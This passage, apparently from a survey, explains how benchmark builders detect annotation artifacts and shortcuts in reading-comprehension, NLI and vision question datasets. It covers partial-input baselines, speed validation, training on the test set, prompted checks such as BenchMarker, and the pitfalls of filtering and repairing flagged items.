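Having people guess the answer before they see the passage adds only one page, and it shows what they can guess without the passage, which ordinary validation can't. The 60% rule is lenient, though. With 32 people per question, it flags a question only if at least 20 guess correctly. If each person had a 40% chance of guessing correctly, well above the 25% expected from random choice, the rule would flag the question only about 1% of the time, so a dataset could be full of such questions and still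 pass. The researchers could have found the problem by averaging the guesses over all the questions, since a small excess over chance on each one becomes clear over hundreds.

OneStopQA was harder to guess than RACE, for both people and RoBERTa, but the difference can't be attributed to the pilot alone. The writing guidelines also asked for answers of similar length and discouraged wrong answers that were simply the opposite of the right one. If one answer in a question had to stand out, the writers were supposed to make each type of answer stand out equally often across the dataset. A final round of editing evened out the average lengths of the four types to between 6.9 and 8.1 words. Unlike the 60% rule, these rules deal with patterns across questions.

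Test-makers do not routinely check whether people can answer questions without the passage. Researchers have long called for such checks, according to *Increasing the Routine Feasibility of Passage Independence Checks for Multiple Choice Tests*, but the best version needs a larger field trial, in which people answer the questions both with and without the passage. The paper proposes using large language models in place of the people who don't see the passage, and tests this on 79 questions from PIRLS, an international reading test for schoolchildren.

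The results for RACE and OneStopQA are a reason to be careful about substituting models' guesses for people's. RoBERTa's guesses reasonably indicated that RACE was easier to guess overall than OneStopQA, but they were almost no help in identifying which questions people could guess. Newer models may be better stand-ins, since *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* finds that their reasoning from the answer options often goes beyond simple cues. Designers of a school test would still need to compare the models' guesses with those of real pupils before using them to pick out bad questions. For a dataset meant to test models, the model's own guesses are the ones that matter, and a panel of people could easily miss questions that the model guesses correctly.

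## Checks that look for shortcuts before a dataset is released

Dataset builders have also tried checks meant to show how much of each item a solver needs, which ordinary validation can't show. Some give people a different task, such as looking for patterns as the data comes in or answering under a time limit. Others hide part of each item from a model and measure how well it does.

### Linguists who watch the data arrive

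Someone who counts words during data collection can warn the writers about a cue before they write thousands more items. In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) tested this idea on NLI. They split crowd workers into three groups, which wrote hypotheses to fit given labels in five week-long rounds. One group worked much as MultiNLI's writers had. For the other two, five of the researchers, all with graduate training in linguistics, studied the data after every round. They trained a hypothesis-only model, calculated the pointwise mutual information between words and labels, and looked for other habits in the hypotheses. One of these two groups could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom.

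After each round, the linguists banned five to seven more words that had become cues for a label. They also paid workers bonuses of 5 to 10 cents for optional challenges. One challenge was to write a hypothesis that shared no content words with the premise. For the premise "and she doesn't floss while driving", a worker wrote the neutral hypothesis "The woman has an automated car". Another challenge was to use a word banned under one label in a hypothesis for a different label. This spreads the cue across labels, which Gururangan and colleagues had thought might work better than removing it.

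Hypothesis-only accuracy rose in all three groups as the data grew, but less in the two groups with linguists. That difference was only just significant (p = 0.049), and accuracy stayed above chance in every group. The linguists' data was harder for a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI, which scored 82% and 84% on it, compared with 87% on the unaided group's data. However, training on the linguists' data didn't make models any better on other NLI datasets. The linguists worked 10 to 12 hours a week, which made each example about 31% more expensive, and the chatroom added further cost without any measurable benefit.

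Annotator agreement (kappa) was 0.71 for the unaided group but 0.64 and 0.63 for the others, probably because the challenges produced pairs that were harder to label. Builders who relied on kappa would have wrongly concluded that the linguists were making the data worse.

### Validators against the clock

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) is a multiple-choice reading test on articles of about 5,000 words and punctuation marks. Most of its 22 question writers had degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. For the ordinary check, three or five validators read each article without a time limit and answered the questions. Five other people then did a "speed validation". Each saw the question and its four options, pressed a button to reveal the article, and had 40 seconds to skim it or search it for keywords. The article then disappeared, and they had five seconds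 to choose an answer.

Pang and colleagues classed a question as hard if most of the timed workers got it wrong. They paid writers a bonus for each hard question that the untimed validators could answer. Of the 6,737 questions, 49.9% were hard. The untimed validators had also agreed on the answers to the other half, so only the timed test showed that people could find those answers without much reading.

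Questions that are hard to answer by skimming an article can still be guessable without it. Pang and colleagues trained a model on only the questions and options, and it scored 43.3% overall and 38.2% on the hard questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. The same model scored 55.4% with relevant excerpts from the article, only about 12 points higher. Pang and colleagues suggest that models of the time weren't making good use of the text.

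The speed test could also have measured guessing. The timed workers read the question and options before they pressed the button, so asking them to guess then, as Berzak and colleagues did in their pilot, would have taken a few seconds. Five people per question is also a small sample. If each had a 40% chance of answering correctly, a majority would still be wrong about 68% of the time, and the question would count as hard.

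### Writers who try to fool a model

Another approach is to have writers try to fool a model. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) describes how ANLI was built this way over three rounds of increasing difficulty. A hypothesis with a familiar cue usually won't fool a model that has learned the cue, so writers have a reason to avoid the cue even if they couldn't say what it is. Ordinary validation gives them no such reason. Parrish and colleagues report that ANLI has a large gap between human and model performance, though they add that each worker decides how to fool the model.

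The weakness of this method is that the result depends on the model used to test the data. The survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) warns that collecting data against one model can bias the data towards that model. Its example is SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset that most models did poorly on when it came out but that BERT soon solved. SWAG's builders had selected the wrong answer options with a group of classifiers, many of which were given only part of each item. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* concludes that such a method can produce data just difficult enough to defeat the classifiers used to build it.

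### Training a model on the test itself

SNLI has half a million pairs, enough to train the hypothesis-only models that revealed its cues. Many newer benchmarks have only a test set, so researchers usually prompt an already trained model with part of the input hidden. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that this misses too much. They recommend that builders train a model on the test questions themselves before release, with the most important input removed. For their benchmarks, which ask questions about images or videos, that means removing the image or video.

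The method divides the questions at random into five groups, or folds. A language model, Qwen2-7B, trains on the text and correct answers of four folds and then answers the fifth. After five rounds, every question has a score from a model that never trained on it. For a multiple-choice question $i$, the score is

$$s(x_i) = p_{-f(i)}(y_i \mid t_i)$$

Here $t_i$ is the text of the question and its options, $y_i$ is the correct option, and $p_{-f(i)}$ is the probability from the model trained on every fold except the one containing question $i$. For questions with a numerical answer, $s$ measures how close the model's answer is to the right one. A high $s$ means that a solver could probably answer the question without the picture, and the average of $s$ over all questions gives a score for the whole benchmark.

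Brown and colleagues then subtract the same model's score before any training. The gain is what the model learned from patterns in the benchmark, beyond what it could already do. The scores below are percentages, and the gains are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
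| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, which have the largest gains, both use question templates. VSI-Bench asks about videos of rooms, and over half of the answers to its counting questions are "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer to the camera, books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that included them, while a bookcase was closer in none of its 42. A person who checked each answer against its image or video would have found nothing wrong.

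Training a model can reveal shortcuts that prompting alone misses, as VSI-Bench and MMStar show. MMStar's builders chose questions that were supposed to require the image. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 24.2% on MMStar and 25.5% on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so a builder who only prompted the model would have passed both. Training raised its scores by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions.

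MMMU, which tests academic knowledge, shows the opposite result. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the images, but training Qwen2-7B on the text did not improve its accuracy. Brown and colleagues conclude that models answer these questions mostly by using knowledge from earlier training. That is still a problem for a test of vision, but removing repeated patterns from the questions wouldn't fix it.

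Models also pick up VSI-Bench's patterns in practice. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions that used the same templates but were about different rooms. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. Without the second result, the gain would have looked like a large improvement in spatial understanding.

For template-based benchmarks, they also offer a version that needs less computation. It uses a random forest, a classifier made up of many small decision trees, which trains in seconds and shows which features it relies on. For questions about an object's size, it relied almost entirely on the average size of that type of object in the other questions. Dishwashers, for instance, are nearly all the same size. A dataset builder could drop such objects or find more varied ones.

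The scores are somewhat noisy. CV-Bench's gain varied from about 13 to 18 points when Brown and colleagues repeated the training or changed the folds. Random folds also let the model learn about a room from one question and use that knowledge to answer another. This sharing explained little of VSI-Bench's gain, which fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points when they kept all the questions about a room in the same fold. A small gain is weaker evidence than a large one, because a stronger model might find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed.

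The effort involved is no longer a strong reason to skip the test. The full procedure took about 36 minutes on one GPU for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions. Language models can also build simple baselines by themselves. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, had Claude Opus 5 do this for 36 prediction tasks from scientific papers. On the median task, its baseline achieved 95.5% of the published model's improvement over a trivial predictor, such as always giving the most common answer. Those baselines used the whole input, but hiding part of it would require only a small change to the instructions.

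### A prompted check on SEA-NLI

To avoid annotation artifacts, *SEA-NLI* had GPT-5.2 write the premises and hypotheses under strict rules. For example, it couldn't make a contradiction just by adding "not", and the hypotheses for one premise could differ in length by at most four words. Word counts in a pilot set showed that some words went with particular labels, so *SEA-NLI* also banned hedges such as "might" from neutral hypotheses. Then 27 annotators from eight countries checked the pairs, with an agreement score of 0.96 out of 1.

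The builders' hypothesis-only scores of 21% to 29% came from two language models, and the paper concludes from them that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts. The builders almost certainly prompted the models in this test without training them on hypotheses. The paper does not mention training either model that way, and the scores it lists for the same models with the premises match almost exactly the results of its main experiment, where the models only answered prompts.

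A prompted model can use only cues it has already learned. It may have learned from older datasets that negation suggests a contradiction, but SEA-NLI's rules had removed that cue. Suppose GPT-5.2 tended to put food in bowls when it wrote contradictions and on plates when it wrote entailments. A prompted model given only one hypothesis, about a bowl of noodles, could not detect this pattern. A model trained on a thousand labelled hypotheses could easily learn it, just as Qwen2-7B learned that the answer to a counting question is often "2".

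The comparison with random guessing is also misleading, because the scores are F1 scores and not accuracies. The sensible answer to a hypothesis with no premise is "neutral". If a model always gave that answer on a set with equal numbers of each label, its accuracy would be one third. Its precision for neutral would be 1/3 and its recall 1, and it would score zero on the other two labels. Its average F1 would therefore be

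$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{2 \cdot \frac{1}{3} \cdot 1}{\frac{1}{3} + 1} + 0 + 0\right) = \frac{1}{6} \approx 17\%$$

On the balanced part of SEA-NLI, which the paper calls the normal set, the two models scored between 21% and 24%. They could have got these scores by answering "neutral" most of the time, and the scores don't necessarily mean that the models did worse than chance. The paper doesn't break down the hypothesis-only answers by label, but even with the premise, one model made most of its mistakes by calling contradictions neutral.

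The same appendix contains evidence of a cue that the prompted models missed. Entailed hypotheses in SEA-NLI tend to be the longest and neutral ones the shortest. The builders tried a rule that labelled hypotheses by their length rank, without using the premises. It scored 39% on the English version of the normal set, where the language models scored 21%. On the data before filtering, the rule scored 51% and annotators' agreement was 0.99.

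A better test would train a classifier on the hypotheses and score it on held-out folds, keeping all the hypotheses for one premise in the same fold. SEA-NLI has only 2,160 pairs, but MMStar and MMMU's validation set are small too. The length rule suggests that a trained classifier would score above chance, though we can't know by how much without running it.

Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues (2026), in *LongSocialBench*, followed a similar procedure for 1,462 multiple-choice questions about long online discussions. They gave writers rules against revealing wording, and a second contributor answered each question independently, matching the writer's answer 91% of the time. Models scored 31.5% when given only the four options and 38.0% when given the question without the discussion. Liu and colleagues describe these scores as limited, though guessing would give 25% and models averaged 43.9%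 with the whole discussion. The models therefore achieved roughly two thirds of their margin over chance without the discussion. Training a model on the questions could have raised that share, but Liu and colleagues don't report doing so.

### When the options are enough

A high score on incomplete items also needs interpretation. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* gave twelve language models only the answer options from three benchmarks, and all twelve beat random guessing. GPT-5 did best on ARC, a set of school science questions, where it chose the right option 55.7% of the time.

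The researchers sorted 180 of the models' written explanations by the strategy used to choose an answer. Some strategies were plainly shortcuts, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In other explanations, the model ruled out options that were false in themselves, recalled a relevant fact, or tried to work out what the question had been. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it then chose the right option and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. Explanations that relied on superficial cues were more common among the wrong answers.

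This is decent evidence that many of the successes involved real knowledge of science, but a model's written reasoning may not be how it reached its answer. In one of three checks on this, the researchers planted obvious cues among the options, such as duplicates, and the explanations mentioned them. They still call the explanations soft evidence. They also can't rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training, which would make guessing them much less impressive.

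*BenchMarker* automatically checks multiple-choice items for shortcuts. Three language models each see only the options, reason step by step, choose an answer and guess the question. Another model then judges whether the guessed question means the same as the real one. BenchMarker flags an item if the models choose the right answer but fail to reconstruct the question. On 271 items that a researcher had labelled by hand, the best judge, GPT-5, agreed with the human label 82% of the time, compared with 64% for always answering "no flaw".

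In an audit of twelve benchmarks, BenchMarker flagged as many as 21% of the items in one dataset. However, it only prompts its models and doesn't train them, so it has the same limitation as SEA-NLI's test. It can find an option that stands out from the other three, but it would probably miss a weak pattern that a model could learn only from thousands of answers.

Whether reconstructing the question should count as a shortcut depends on what the test is for. In the earlier recycling example, a model that guesses the question has used the science knowledge the test is supposed to measure. A model that did the same on a reading test would have skipped the reading the test is supposed to measure. SNLI is closer to the reading test, because labelling a hypothesis is supposed to involve comparing it with a premise. BenchMarker's rule is therefore too lenient for datasets like SNLI, whose builders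 should worry about any success without the premise, even if it takes sophisticated guessing.

### Cues that need both halves

A model trained on only part of each item can't detect a shortcut that depends on the missing part. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* demonstrates this with altered versions of SNLI. In one version, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber made three copies of every premise-hypothesis pair, one for each label, and replaced the premise with the label, such as the word "Entailment". A model that sees the premise can get every answer right from that word, but a hypothesis-only model does no better than chance because each hypothesis appears equally often with every label.

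A premise-only model would expose that trick immediately, so they built a version that defeats both tests. They added a code letter to the premise and another to the hypothesis. The two letters together determine the label:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in the premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
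| E in the premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each row and each column contains all three labels, so one letter alone doesn't help predict the answer. A model given both letters only has to learn nine combinations. The $z$-statistic would also miss this cue because it tests features one at a time.

No writer would leave a code like this by accident, so Feng and colleagues also looked for something similar in the real SNLI. They trained BERT on each hypothesis plus the last noun of its premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1% with the hypothesis alone to 74.6%, compared with 88.3% for the full pair. If "hard" items are those that the hypothesis-only model got wrong, the extra noun solved

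$$\frac{74.6 - 70.1}{100 - 70.1} \approx 15\%$$

of them. In one such item, the premise is "A young boy hanging on a pole smiling at the camera" and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying." The hypothesis-only model chose entailment. Given the word "camera", the model switched to contradiction, which is correct.

Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the extra noun seems useless to a person. That is a little too strong. People usually smile at cameras, so "camera" is a reasonable hint that the boy isn't crying. The connection is even clearer in their other example, where the noun is "train" and the hypothesis is about a boy playing with toys. Some of the 15% may therefore be crude inference from very little evidence. But the model still answered without being given what the boy was doing, and the usual hypothesis-only test had classified these items as requiring the premise.

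In SEA-NLI, entailed hypotheses share the most words with their premises, and neutral ones share the fewest. A rule that labelled hypotheses by this overlap alone scored 54% on the normal set. No hypothesis-only test could detect this cue, even with a trained model. SEA-NLI's builders found it because they already suspected word overlap and tested for it. Feng and colleagues point out that each such test rules out only one shortcut, and that nobody can list them all.

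### What filtering and repair leave behind

Deleting the items that a check flags can replace one cue with another, as it would for the word "no" in SNLI. Suppose that a benchmark has 100 counting questions. The answer is 2 for 55 of them, 3 for 25 and 4 for 20, so a solver who always answers "2" scores 55%. A model trained on these questions would do best on the 55, so a builder might delete them all. The answer would then be 3 for 25 of the remaining 45, and a solver who always answered "3" would score 56%. Deleting only 30 of the 55 would work much better, because no single answer would then be right more than 36% of the time.

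Brown and colleagues suggest deleting questions in small batches, retraining the model after each batch, and comparing every deletion with removing the same number of questions at random. For VSI-Bench, their handwritten filters deleted 54% of the questions. The score of their specially trained video model fell from 44.7% to 32.0% without the videos, but only from 57.1% to 48.7% with them. The gap between the two scores therefore grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while random deletion left it at 12.4. Deleting questions automatically in batches, separately for each question type, produced a gap of 14.1 to 14.7 points.

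The filters removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones, so a model's total score on the shorter benchmark depends on a different mix of skills than its score on the original. Brown and colleagues released it as a separate test for that reason. They acknowledge that they did not rerun their check on the remaining questions, although they recommend that others do so.

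SEA-NLI filtered more aggressively. It trained a simple classifier on the words in each pair and also used DeBERTa, a strong NLI model. It kept a pair only if both models labelled it incorrectly, and had GPT-5.2 rewrite the rest, for up to four rounds. The reasoning was that a model without knowledge of Southeast Asian culture could label a pair correctly only through a shortcut. But DeBERTa might have labelled some pairs correctly by using the meaning of the sentences, since some inferences about a Thai drinks stall don't require knowledge of Thailand.

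Keeping only a model's mistakes also favours pairs whose labels are wrong, because a good model will often disagree with those labels. Human validation helps with this, and SEA-NLI's annotators changed 8.9% of the labels, but they could not have corrected the cues in the same way. On the hard set, which consists of the rewritten pairs, the length rule scored 54%, slightly more than on the unfiltered data. The builders attribute this to the set's larger share of entailments, which results from the filtering and gives a solver another reason to guess "entailment".

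Rewriting individual items carries similar risks. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* describes a successful repair of a question about which object would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. A model shown only the options chose the engine because it was the only one that didn't belong in a kitchen. The researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, also a correct answer, and the model then chose the glass bottle.

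That repair involved one item and people who understood the problem. BenchMarker's audit covered larger efforts, including MMLU-Pro, a revision of a popular knowledge test that used a language model to write additional wrong options. Models' scores fell as intended, but the audit found that some of the new options were implausible and that some questions now had more than one right answer. Scores can therefore fall because a repair removed a shortcut or because it broke the question. Validators who read the whole item can help determine which happened, since they would notice a second right answer.
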